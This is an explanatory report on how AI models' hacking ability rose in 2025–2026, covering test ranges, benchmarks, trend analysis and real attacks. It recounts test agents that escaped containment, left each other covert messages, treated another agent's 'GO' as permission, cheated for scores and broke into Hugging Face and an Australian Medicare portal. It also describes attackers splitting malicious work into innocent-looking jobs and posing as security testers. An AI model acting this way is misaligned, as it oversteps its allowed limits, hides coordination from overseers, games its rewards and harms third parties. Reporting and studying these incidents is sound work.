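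The two Astra models reached the goal by forming hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on its earlier ranges. That may be partly because models could follow a planted route on those ranges and had little need to invent anything, so nobody can tell how much of this ability older models had. Sol, at least, didn't have enough of it to solve Zero Energy under the same test.

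AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a broad goal. AISI's test was closer to this second criterion, though it is debatable whether Zero Energy was hardened enough to count.

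### What the limits of the test leave standing

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber could do. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it then released the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help. Results with and without safeguards could differ greatly, as they did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. But safeguards only restrict who can use Astra's abilities, so the findings still apply, most directly to approved security customers, who get a version with fewer refusals, and to anyone who gets around the filters.

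The misconfiguration of the range's router is a bigger problem for the result, because it let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which AISI had meant to be the first obstacle. AISI calls this position assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The Zero Energy result therefore does not prove that a model can break into a hardened company from the internet.

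The error does not affect the later part of the attack, in which the models started with a connection but no login details and gained control of the research systems. An intruder who has tricked an employee into opening a malicious attachment is in much the same position, so the test is still relevant to real companies. The comparison between models is also still valid, because the error was in the range itself and Sol presumably had the same head start. Most of the comparison with April still applies, since The Last Ones also starts inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

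Real networks, including AISI's own, also have holes that their builders missed. When AISI had models examine its cloud systems, one found that an ordinary user could access other users' work and data by chaining five separate steps. The search cost under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. This is a single case, and finding a path doesn't show that a model could carry out the attack. It does show that models can find multi-step routes through a system that wasn't built as a test.

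Zero Energy had no security team either. Its endpoint protection ran by itself, with no person or AI system to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two simulated attacks that illustrate how much such a response can matter. Human testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated them and shut the attack down, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

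GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than fifteen hours, which would give an attentive team a fair amount of time to notice the attack. Limited evidence also suggests that the models have not become much better at staying hidden. On a set of short tasks run by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% in the evasion category and Sol scored 51%. In simulated network attacks, Astra succeeded every time, up from 94% for Sol. A test with active defenders might therefore show a much smaller difference between the two models than Zero Energy did.

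The remaining conclusion applies to networks that have automated protection but nobody watching them. This situation is not rare. With its one computer person away, the architects' firm would be in it even if its security were much better.

The word "hardened" also needs some qualification. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, including Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory. The machines also lacked the security updates released since September, so they were at least two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Either gap might have made the attack easier, but the results do not show by how much. The models beat a well-designed network that lacked some important protections. Many real companies are less secure than that, but the result may not apply to a bank or an intelligence agency.

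Irregular's tests of individual products suggest where the limit was in September. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any in the hardest grade, and Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because an attacker inside a network can look for the weakest connection between dozens of systems instead of having to defeat one particular product.

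Zero Energy's small size makes the result harder to apply to other networks. A larger network might be easier or harder to attack, because it would offer more ways in but also more places to get lost. Zero Energy also has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate. The test's goal was narrow too, because the model only had to gain administrative control. That is usually the hard part of an attack, but AISI did not test whether a model could then keep its access for weeks or do real damage.

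Other features of the test probably held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI believes that a better harness, a bigger budget or human direction could each improve the results, which it therefore describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also did not measure uplift. It has not yet run other companies' models on the range, so the result does not show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

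### Evidence from a different tester

Irregular's test of long attacks, *CyScenarioBench*, includes some of what Zero Energy leaves out. Irregular says it studies real break-ins, maps the choices the attackers faced, and builds new simulated organisations in which a model faces similar choices. The organisations have monitoring tools that react to what the intruder does, and simulated employees, some more gullible than others, whom the model can try to deceive. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in a recording of a meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that no model can learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic they are.

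Irregular and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. It succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

This supports AISI's main finding, since a second tester using a different test design also found that Astra was much better than Sol at carrying an attack through to the end. The size of the improvement looks quite different, however. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded every time, while on CyScenarioBench the success rate roughly doubled. A single range with one goal can easily exaggerate such a difference, because a model that is slightly too weak for one necessary step fails every time. Ten scenarios of varying difficulty give a steadier measure.

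Astra also failed about two in five attempts on CyScenarioBench, though it failed none of its completed runs on Zero Energy. The simulated staff and reacting monitors may have caused some of those failures, but Irregular has not published a breakdown separating their effect from the difficulty of the attacks. Irregular also acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a working organisation's defences and people, and that it still has only coarse tools for measuring how small errors build up over a long attack.

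## What have real attacks and accidents shown?

The evidence from real networks comes from deliberate attacks using AI models and from accidents in which AI companies' own models broke into other organisations. The largest accident is better documented than any of the deliberate attacks because the company had a record of what its models did and the victim had already publicly disclosed the break-in.

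### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations. (An agent is a model whose harness lets it carry out a long task by itself.) The attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Their targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

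The attackers chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, none of which looked malicious by itself. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen logins on one system after another, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen logins, and the choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

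Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but people still made the most important decisions. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes invented findings, such as login details that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that independent analysts saw little new in those tools and thought the novelty lay in the coordination and volume. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, whose report names no victims.

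### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know which model had carried out the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that five days later OpenAI said the models were its own and had escaped from a test.

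OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards on models that were not meant to have internet access. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol played a smaller part. Many copies of the research model were working on separate tasks and should not have been in contact. But during training in May, agents had begun leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also found flaws in that service that let them reach the internet.

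Agents that were stuck on the test searched other companies' systems for solutions. They found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online, then used two zero-days to run code on the company's machines. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

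The break-in could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the secret string for their task by cheating. They had also read that ExploitGym checks whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and many kept attacking Hugging Face in the hope of satisfying that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The tasks may have been impossible, since 93% of those the agents discussed were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

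OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. One team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents' activity broke the package service on 4 July, and engineers rebuilt it, unintentionally deleting the messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but the investigation that connected it to OpenAI began only on 19 July.

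Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace login details, but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

Other companies soon disclosed accidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found that Claude models had hacked three organisations (Fortune, 2026). Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company. The model also changed that company's internal systems, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. In a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed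 a configuration error by Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors gave the models at Meta and Anthropic internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw to get it.

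In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task, not a hacking test, when it broke into a government portal in June, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The portal provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September, he said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

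Albanese also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to disclose the breach. Some of the delay occurred in Canberra, according to emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected.

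### Out of control, or badly contained?

Much of the coverage of the Hugging Face break-in said that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this description shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries.

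OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it did not do so during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the instructions and harness that ChatGPT customers get. These can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such "misconfigurations" unacceptable and asked for US federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

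The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead treats the incident as documented evidence of loss of control. The best support for this view comes from the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that its task was to exploit the assigned target, not Hugging Face, and that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents declined to take part, and one described the intrusion as clearly unethical.

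At least some of the agents accurately described the limits of their task and then exceeded them, so it is hard to accept Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that the models were simply following instructions. OpenAI also found that such behaviour had become more common during training, where it sometimes earned a reward. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high score.

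Both readings are partly right. Training helps explain why the agents tried to break in, and poor containment explains why they were able to. The importance of each probably varies from case to case. A model that got onto the internet through someone else's mistake, as Meta's did, could have mistaken the outside company for part of the exercise. That explanation is much less plausible for an agent doing health research, whose task did not require breaking into anything.

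### Deliberate attacks in 2026

In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The group planned to use it against many victims, but Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan, possibly before any attack took place. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, but only if the attacker already had a valid password. The evidence for AI's role is indirect. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the code had a tidy, textbook style and included a made-up severity score.

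Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The four operations below all used Claude, but none used the Fable or Mythos models.

| Who acted | What the model did | What people did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian state espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Directed the intrusions and refined the automated workflows | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency; a drone vision system's software kit |
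| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Explored victims' systems and copied data | Set broad goals and demanded ransoms | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; data belonging to about 200 customers of another company |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for new flaws around the clock and scouted foreign governments | Built the workflows and took part in the intrusions | Students' personal data from an education company; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
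| A French-speaking hacktivist | Helped build an exploit for an undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites | Chose political targets and supplied stolen access to Claude | About 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions |

These operations did far more damage than the 2025 campaign. In one ShinyHunters case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. But it did not measure what the same people could have done without Claude, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical of misuse.

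The reported attack on an Asian government took place in Taiwan in July. Dream, an Israeli security company, found nearly 1,400 files from the operation in an online archive. It concluded that the attackers had used two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, to take more than 2,500 personnel records, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Over four days the agents also obtained scores of officials' passwords. They scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, which does not mean they broke into them.

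A day after Dream published its findings, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that government agencies had faced AI-assisted attacks in July (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The ministry said the attacks came from overseas but did not mention China, although CyberScoop referred to suspected Chinese hackers. Dream would not share its data with Reuters or name the targeted government, but the Financial Times, which Dream had briefed first, identified the targets as Taiwanese.

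Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" because the system could change its approach midway without human help. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. These accounts are compatible because, as the security researcher Cris Thomas told Reuters, someone had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream also said that building such a system takes careful adjustment.

In one respect, the agents worked better than Claude had in 2025. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that they identified and discarded seven of their own false findings. That would have saved the operators some checking, but nobody knows how many mistakes the agents missed.

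In September Google described criminals who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and then used AI agents to steal thousands of login details in under six hours. The agents did their own troubleshooting. But Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google's report covered April to June, so it does not contradict Dream's account of July.

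### Why test results and damage differ

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range in every run. The known attackers, by contrast, mostly stole data from organisations with ordinary weaknesses, and none of the cases above put a hospital or a power station out of action. Timing explains part of the difference, because Anthropic's cases end in August and OpenAI did not release the first Astra model until September.

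The accidents make it harder to argue that the tests are simply unrealistic. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, who detected the intrusion, but the agents still got deep into its systems by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about. However, the agents had advantages that few criminals could match: a model that OpenAI had not released, reduced safeguards, an unusually large amount of computing power, and a way to pool what separate copies had learned.

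Slow adoption is only part of the explanation. In Google's May report, attackers' most common use of AI was still research and troubleshooting, which suggests that many had made only limited use of it. But Anthropic found that by September every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, now assumes that all attackers use AI in some way. Attackers have evidently adopted AI faster than they have learned to build systems like the one in Taiwan.

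There is better evidence that older methods are often enough to break in. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with compromised login details. AI helps such attackers work faster and against more victims, but this looks like an increase in ordinary crime that makes little use of the models' most impressive abilities.

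Developers' restrictions probably matter most for the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and one criminal who tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model failed every time. However, Fable had been public only since June, so a few more months could change these findings. Restrictions are less effective for older models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a ban generally comes after some misuse has occurred. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using access keys stolen from other customers. Google suspects that a group linked to China ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, where no developer could monitor them.

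Some attacks go unreported, at least for a while. The Medicare breach became public about three months after it happened, and Google's accidents in May also took months to emerge. In these cases, the developer could examine its own records. A small company whose client list is stolen may never notice, and if it does, it will struggle to tell whether a person or a model took it. There could therefore be much more AI-assisted theft than has been reported. A large destructive attack would be much harder to hide, although its victims might not know that AI was involved.

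## Did cyber capability jump in 2026, and why do abilities rise suddenly?

Models had been getting better at hacking for years before 2026, so even a large gain over the previous model could have fit the existing trend. Checking this requires combining many tests into one measure and tracking it far enough back to see that trend.

### Fifteen benchmarks in one index

In June 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Cyber-ECI, a cyber version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index that draws on scores from about fifteen benchmarks. These include AISI's puzzles and ranges, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one concerns defence.

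Many models have taken only some of the tests, so a plain average would favour whichever models happened to take the easy ones. The general index avoids this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It assumes that a model of ability *C*, on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, gets

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Since the tests have many models in common, this puts even a model with only a few results on the same scale as the rest.

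Epoch AI also had to set a maximum score for ExploitGym, so it assumed that a model could exploit at most 584 of the 898 flaws. That figure is a guess, but any maximum of half the flaws or more gives much the same result.

From early 2025, the best models' scores rise in roughly a straight line. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. On the central estimate, Mythos Preview reached in April the level the old trend predicted for November. Its interval is wide enough to include both a good model that came a little early and a jump almost as large as all the progress the trend line covers.

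Many people doubted at the time that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some had seen results from an early version of the model, which was very close to GPT-5.5, rather than from the stronger version that Project Glasswing's partners received in April. Others relied on nearly saturated benchmarks, which the formula shows can hide differences between models. For example, let *a* be 1 and take two models with abilities of 4 and 5. They score 98.2% and 99.3% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, a gap that looks unimportant, but 27% and 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 5. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out in May, were hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend comes from these two benchmarks, AISI's ranges and the smart contracts.

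The index contains too little about finding flaws to show a similar jump in that ability. The closest to a suitable test is a private Anthropic one, in which a model has to find flaws in open-source programs and then exploit them. Mythos Preview made a program crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5. These improvements are respectable but much smaller than the rise from 2 to 181 working Firefox exploits.

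### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devised another way to measure trends in capability. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

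If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. AISI estimated in November 2025 that *d* was eight months for cyber tasks, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives an estimate similar to the later figure. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, also reached a similar estimate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

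| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters | Cyber | Models up to 2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

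All of these estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Peters notes that the human times in the 2025 work relied heavily on AI assistance, and that every long task was a capture-the-flag challenge. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. However, its trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

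Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends, but AISI cannot tell by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of these on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five. A horizon is the point at which a model starts to fail, so it cannot be measured for a model that hardly ever fails. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR had already had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon on software tasks it could only place between 5 and 66 hours.

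AISI has since described the two models' gains as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. In May it would not say whether they were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

Later results favour the faster trend. If Mythos Preview had been an outlier on an unchanged trend, other models should have needed until about November to match it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in late June, scores well above it on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These are only two benchmarks, and OpenAI gave Sol no time limit on ExploitGym, but CyScenarioBench results also favour the faster trend. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, completed none of its scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, and Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% in June. GPT-6 Astra reached 59% in September. If the scenarios stayed the same,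 these scores suggest a fast and fairly steady rise rather than a single jump in April.

The change was far more abrupt on AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. Yet Astra was not far ahead of Sol in general ability, scoring 166 on the general index to Sol's 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The record on that index rose from about 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that pace, a gain of four points in the ten weeks between Sol and Astra is ordinary.

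### The arithmetic of a chain

In the ten-step theft of the architects' drawings, steady gains at each step produced a much steeper rise in completed thefts. The effect is stronger in a longer attack such as The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, and cannot retry, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*^32.

| Chance of success at each step | Whole attack, no retries | Whole attack, one retry per step |
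|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

Without retries, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% makes almost no visible difference. A tester who runs the better model ten times will still see it fail every time in about 70% of cases. Nearly all of the improvement in completing the whole task comes as the per-step rate rises from 90% to 100%.

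This is also how a steady trend in time horizons can produce uneven results on a cyber range. If a model is equally likely to go wrong at any moment in a task, doubling its time horizon means halving its error rate. Suppose a developer's models start with a 90% chance of completing each step and halve their error rate every 4.7 months, as in AISI's February estimate. Their chance of finishing a 32-step attack then rises from 3% to 19%, 44% and finally 67% in about 14 months.

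The published results allow a rough check. If a run ended at the first failed step, a model with a success rate of *p* per step would complete *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^32 steps on average. AISI reported an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that it tested, or about 97.6%. Mythos Preview therefore failed about half as often per step, two months or so after Opus 4.6 came out. On AISI's trend, halving the failure rate should have taken 4.7 months. So Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend here too, and the chain of steps made its advantage look larger.

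The same formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish the range in 22% of runs and Mythos Preview in 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, and Mythos Preview finished three of its ten. Luck could explain these shortfalls, but they may also mean that some steps are harder than others.

The change can be even more abrupt when some steps are much harder than others. If a model completes 31 steps with 99% reliability each but succeeds at the remaining one, such as reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program, only 5% of the time, it will finish about 4% of its runs. If the next model succeeds at that step 90% of the time and is no better at the others, it will finish about 66%, though its average success rate across all 32 steps will barely change. A model's overall score may therefore be a poor guide to how close it is to finishing, and it helps testers to know where the failed runs stopped.

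A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes fewer than one in a thousand of its attacks without retries, 27% with one retry per step, and 77% with two. Noticing a mistake and trying something else can therefore matter more than being right the first time, and AISI had seen older models fail because they couldn't do this. But a retry only helps if the model can tell that the step failed and if the failure did no lasting harm to the attack. On a network where a failed login locks the account or alerts the staff, the column without retries is closer to the truth.

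The steps are not fully independent either. A model that has misunderstood the network will probably get several steps wrong, and one that has understood it will get most of them right. In the extreme case, a model succeeds at every step in nine runs out of ten and fails at every step in the tenth, so it has 90% reliability per step and also completes 90% of its attacks. Real attacks lie between full independence and this extreme, so the powers of *p* exaggerate how sudden the change will be. An attacker with several routes to the goal also depends less on any one step.

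### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers argued about sudden gains well before any model could attack a network. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples include adding three-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering exam questions. As training computation increased, scores stayed close to chance across several model sizes and then rose steeply.

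In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steep rise often came from the scoring. If a test requires an exactly correct answer of *L* tokens, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets the whole answer right with probability of about *p*^*L*, which can rise steeply as *p* nears 1. Scoring the same test by the number of wrong tokens gives about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls smoothly as *p* improves.

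"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps come from how models are scored. Rescoring the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens made the sudden rise gradual. With enough test questions, even the small models gave exact answers slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. A suitable scoring method also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

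Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility but thought it an incomplete explanation, because some of their examples were multiple-choice questions, which do not require a long answer to be exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first. They argued that a steep curve alone does not prove a sudden change inside the model, but they did not claim that every ability grows smoothly.

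Testers aren't entirely free to choose how they measure hacking ability, because an almost complete attack can still fail to achieve its goal. A thief who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to steal the architects' drawings does not have the drawings, just as a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. If people care about finished attacks, then a jump in finished attacks is real for them, even if it follows mathematically from gradual improvement.

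Partial success matters when a person working with the model can supply the missing step. The smooth measure is then the better guide to harm, and the model becomes dangerous well before it can finish the task alone.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, forecasters should also be able to predict many jumps by tracking a smooth measure and working out when the sharp one will jump. Results from The Last Ones give this some support. One model averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and a forecaster who did the arithmetic in February could have expected a first complete attack within months. But this only works if testers can record partial progress on the right task and the smooth measure keeps to its trend, which it did not do in April.

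### What made the models better

Hacking skill comes partly as a by-product of general progress, as Anthropic believes it did with Mythos Preview. A model that understands a complicated program well enough to repair it has much of what it needs to attack it. Software and cyber horizons have also grown at similar rates. General progress had sped up before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the general index rose about 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, and also linked it to reasoning models.

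General coding ability does not fully explain hacking skill, however. Lee scores GPT-6 Astra at 164 on software engineering benchmarks, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. But on ExploitGym, which tests exploit building, Astra scored 42.4% and Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of Fable, scored 30.4%. Astra is stronger than Mythos in mathematics, which may help, and OpenAI published both ExploitGym figures. The gap still suggests that something more specific to hacking, in the training or the test conditions, made a difference.

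Training methods are a likely cause of sudden jumps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the result, which is why it has brought such large gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hacking results can be checked the same way, for example by testing whether a program crashed or whether a hidden string is correct. Training can reward hacking even when developers set no hacking exercises, because breaking into a system can be a shortcut to passing an unrelated check. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded such break-ins.

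This kind of training can also turn a small difference in ability into a large one, because it has nothing to strengthen until a model succeeds. In 64 attempts at a task, a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 96% chance. So training may fail to improve performance on a task for several model generations, then improve it quickly once a slightly better model occasionally succeeds. The companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check how often this happens.

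Larger token budgets and better harnesses also raise scores. According to AISI, recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so combining a newer model with a larger budget achieves more than either would alone.

Most of April's gain seems to have come from the models themselves. AISI gave every model in its time-horizon tests the same 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness, so differences in budget or harness do not explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend. AISI also tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the improvement between them came without any public release.

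An unusually large training run could also have put Mythos Preview ahead of schedule. Anthropic has not said how much computing power it used. If it used an amount that would normally have gone into a later model, some progress would have come early, and a slower period should have followed. No such period is visible in the results since April, which counts against this as the main explanation.

### Is AI development itself speeding up?

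All these causes act faster when companies improve their models faster, and the pace of improvement seems to have risen. In November METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and the company's use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

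The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

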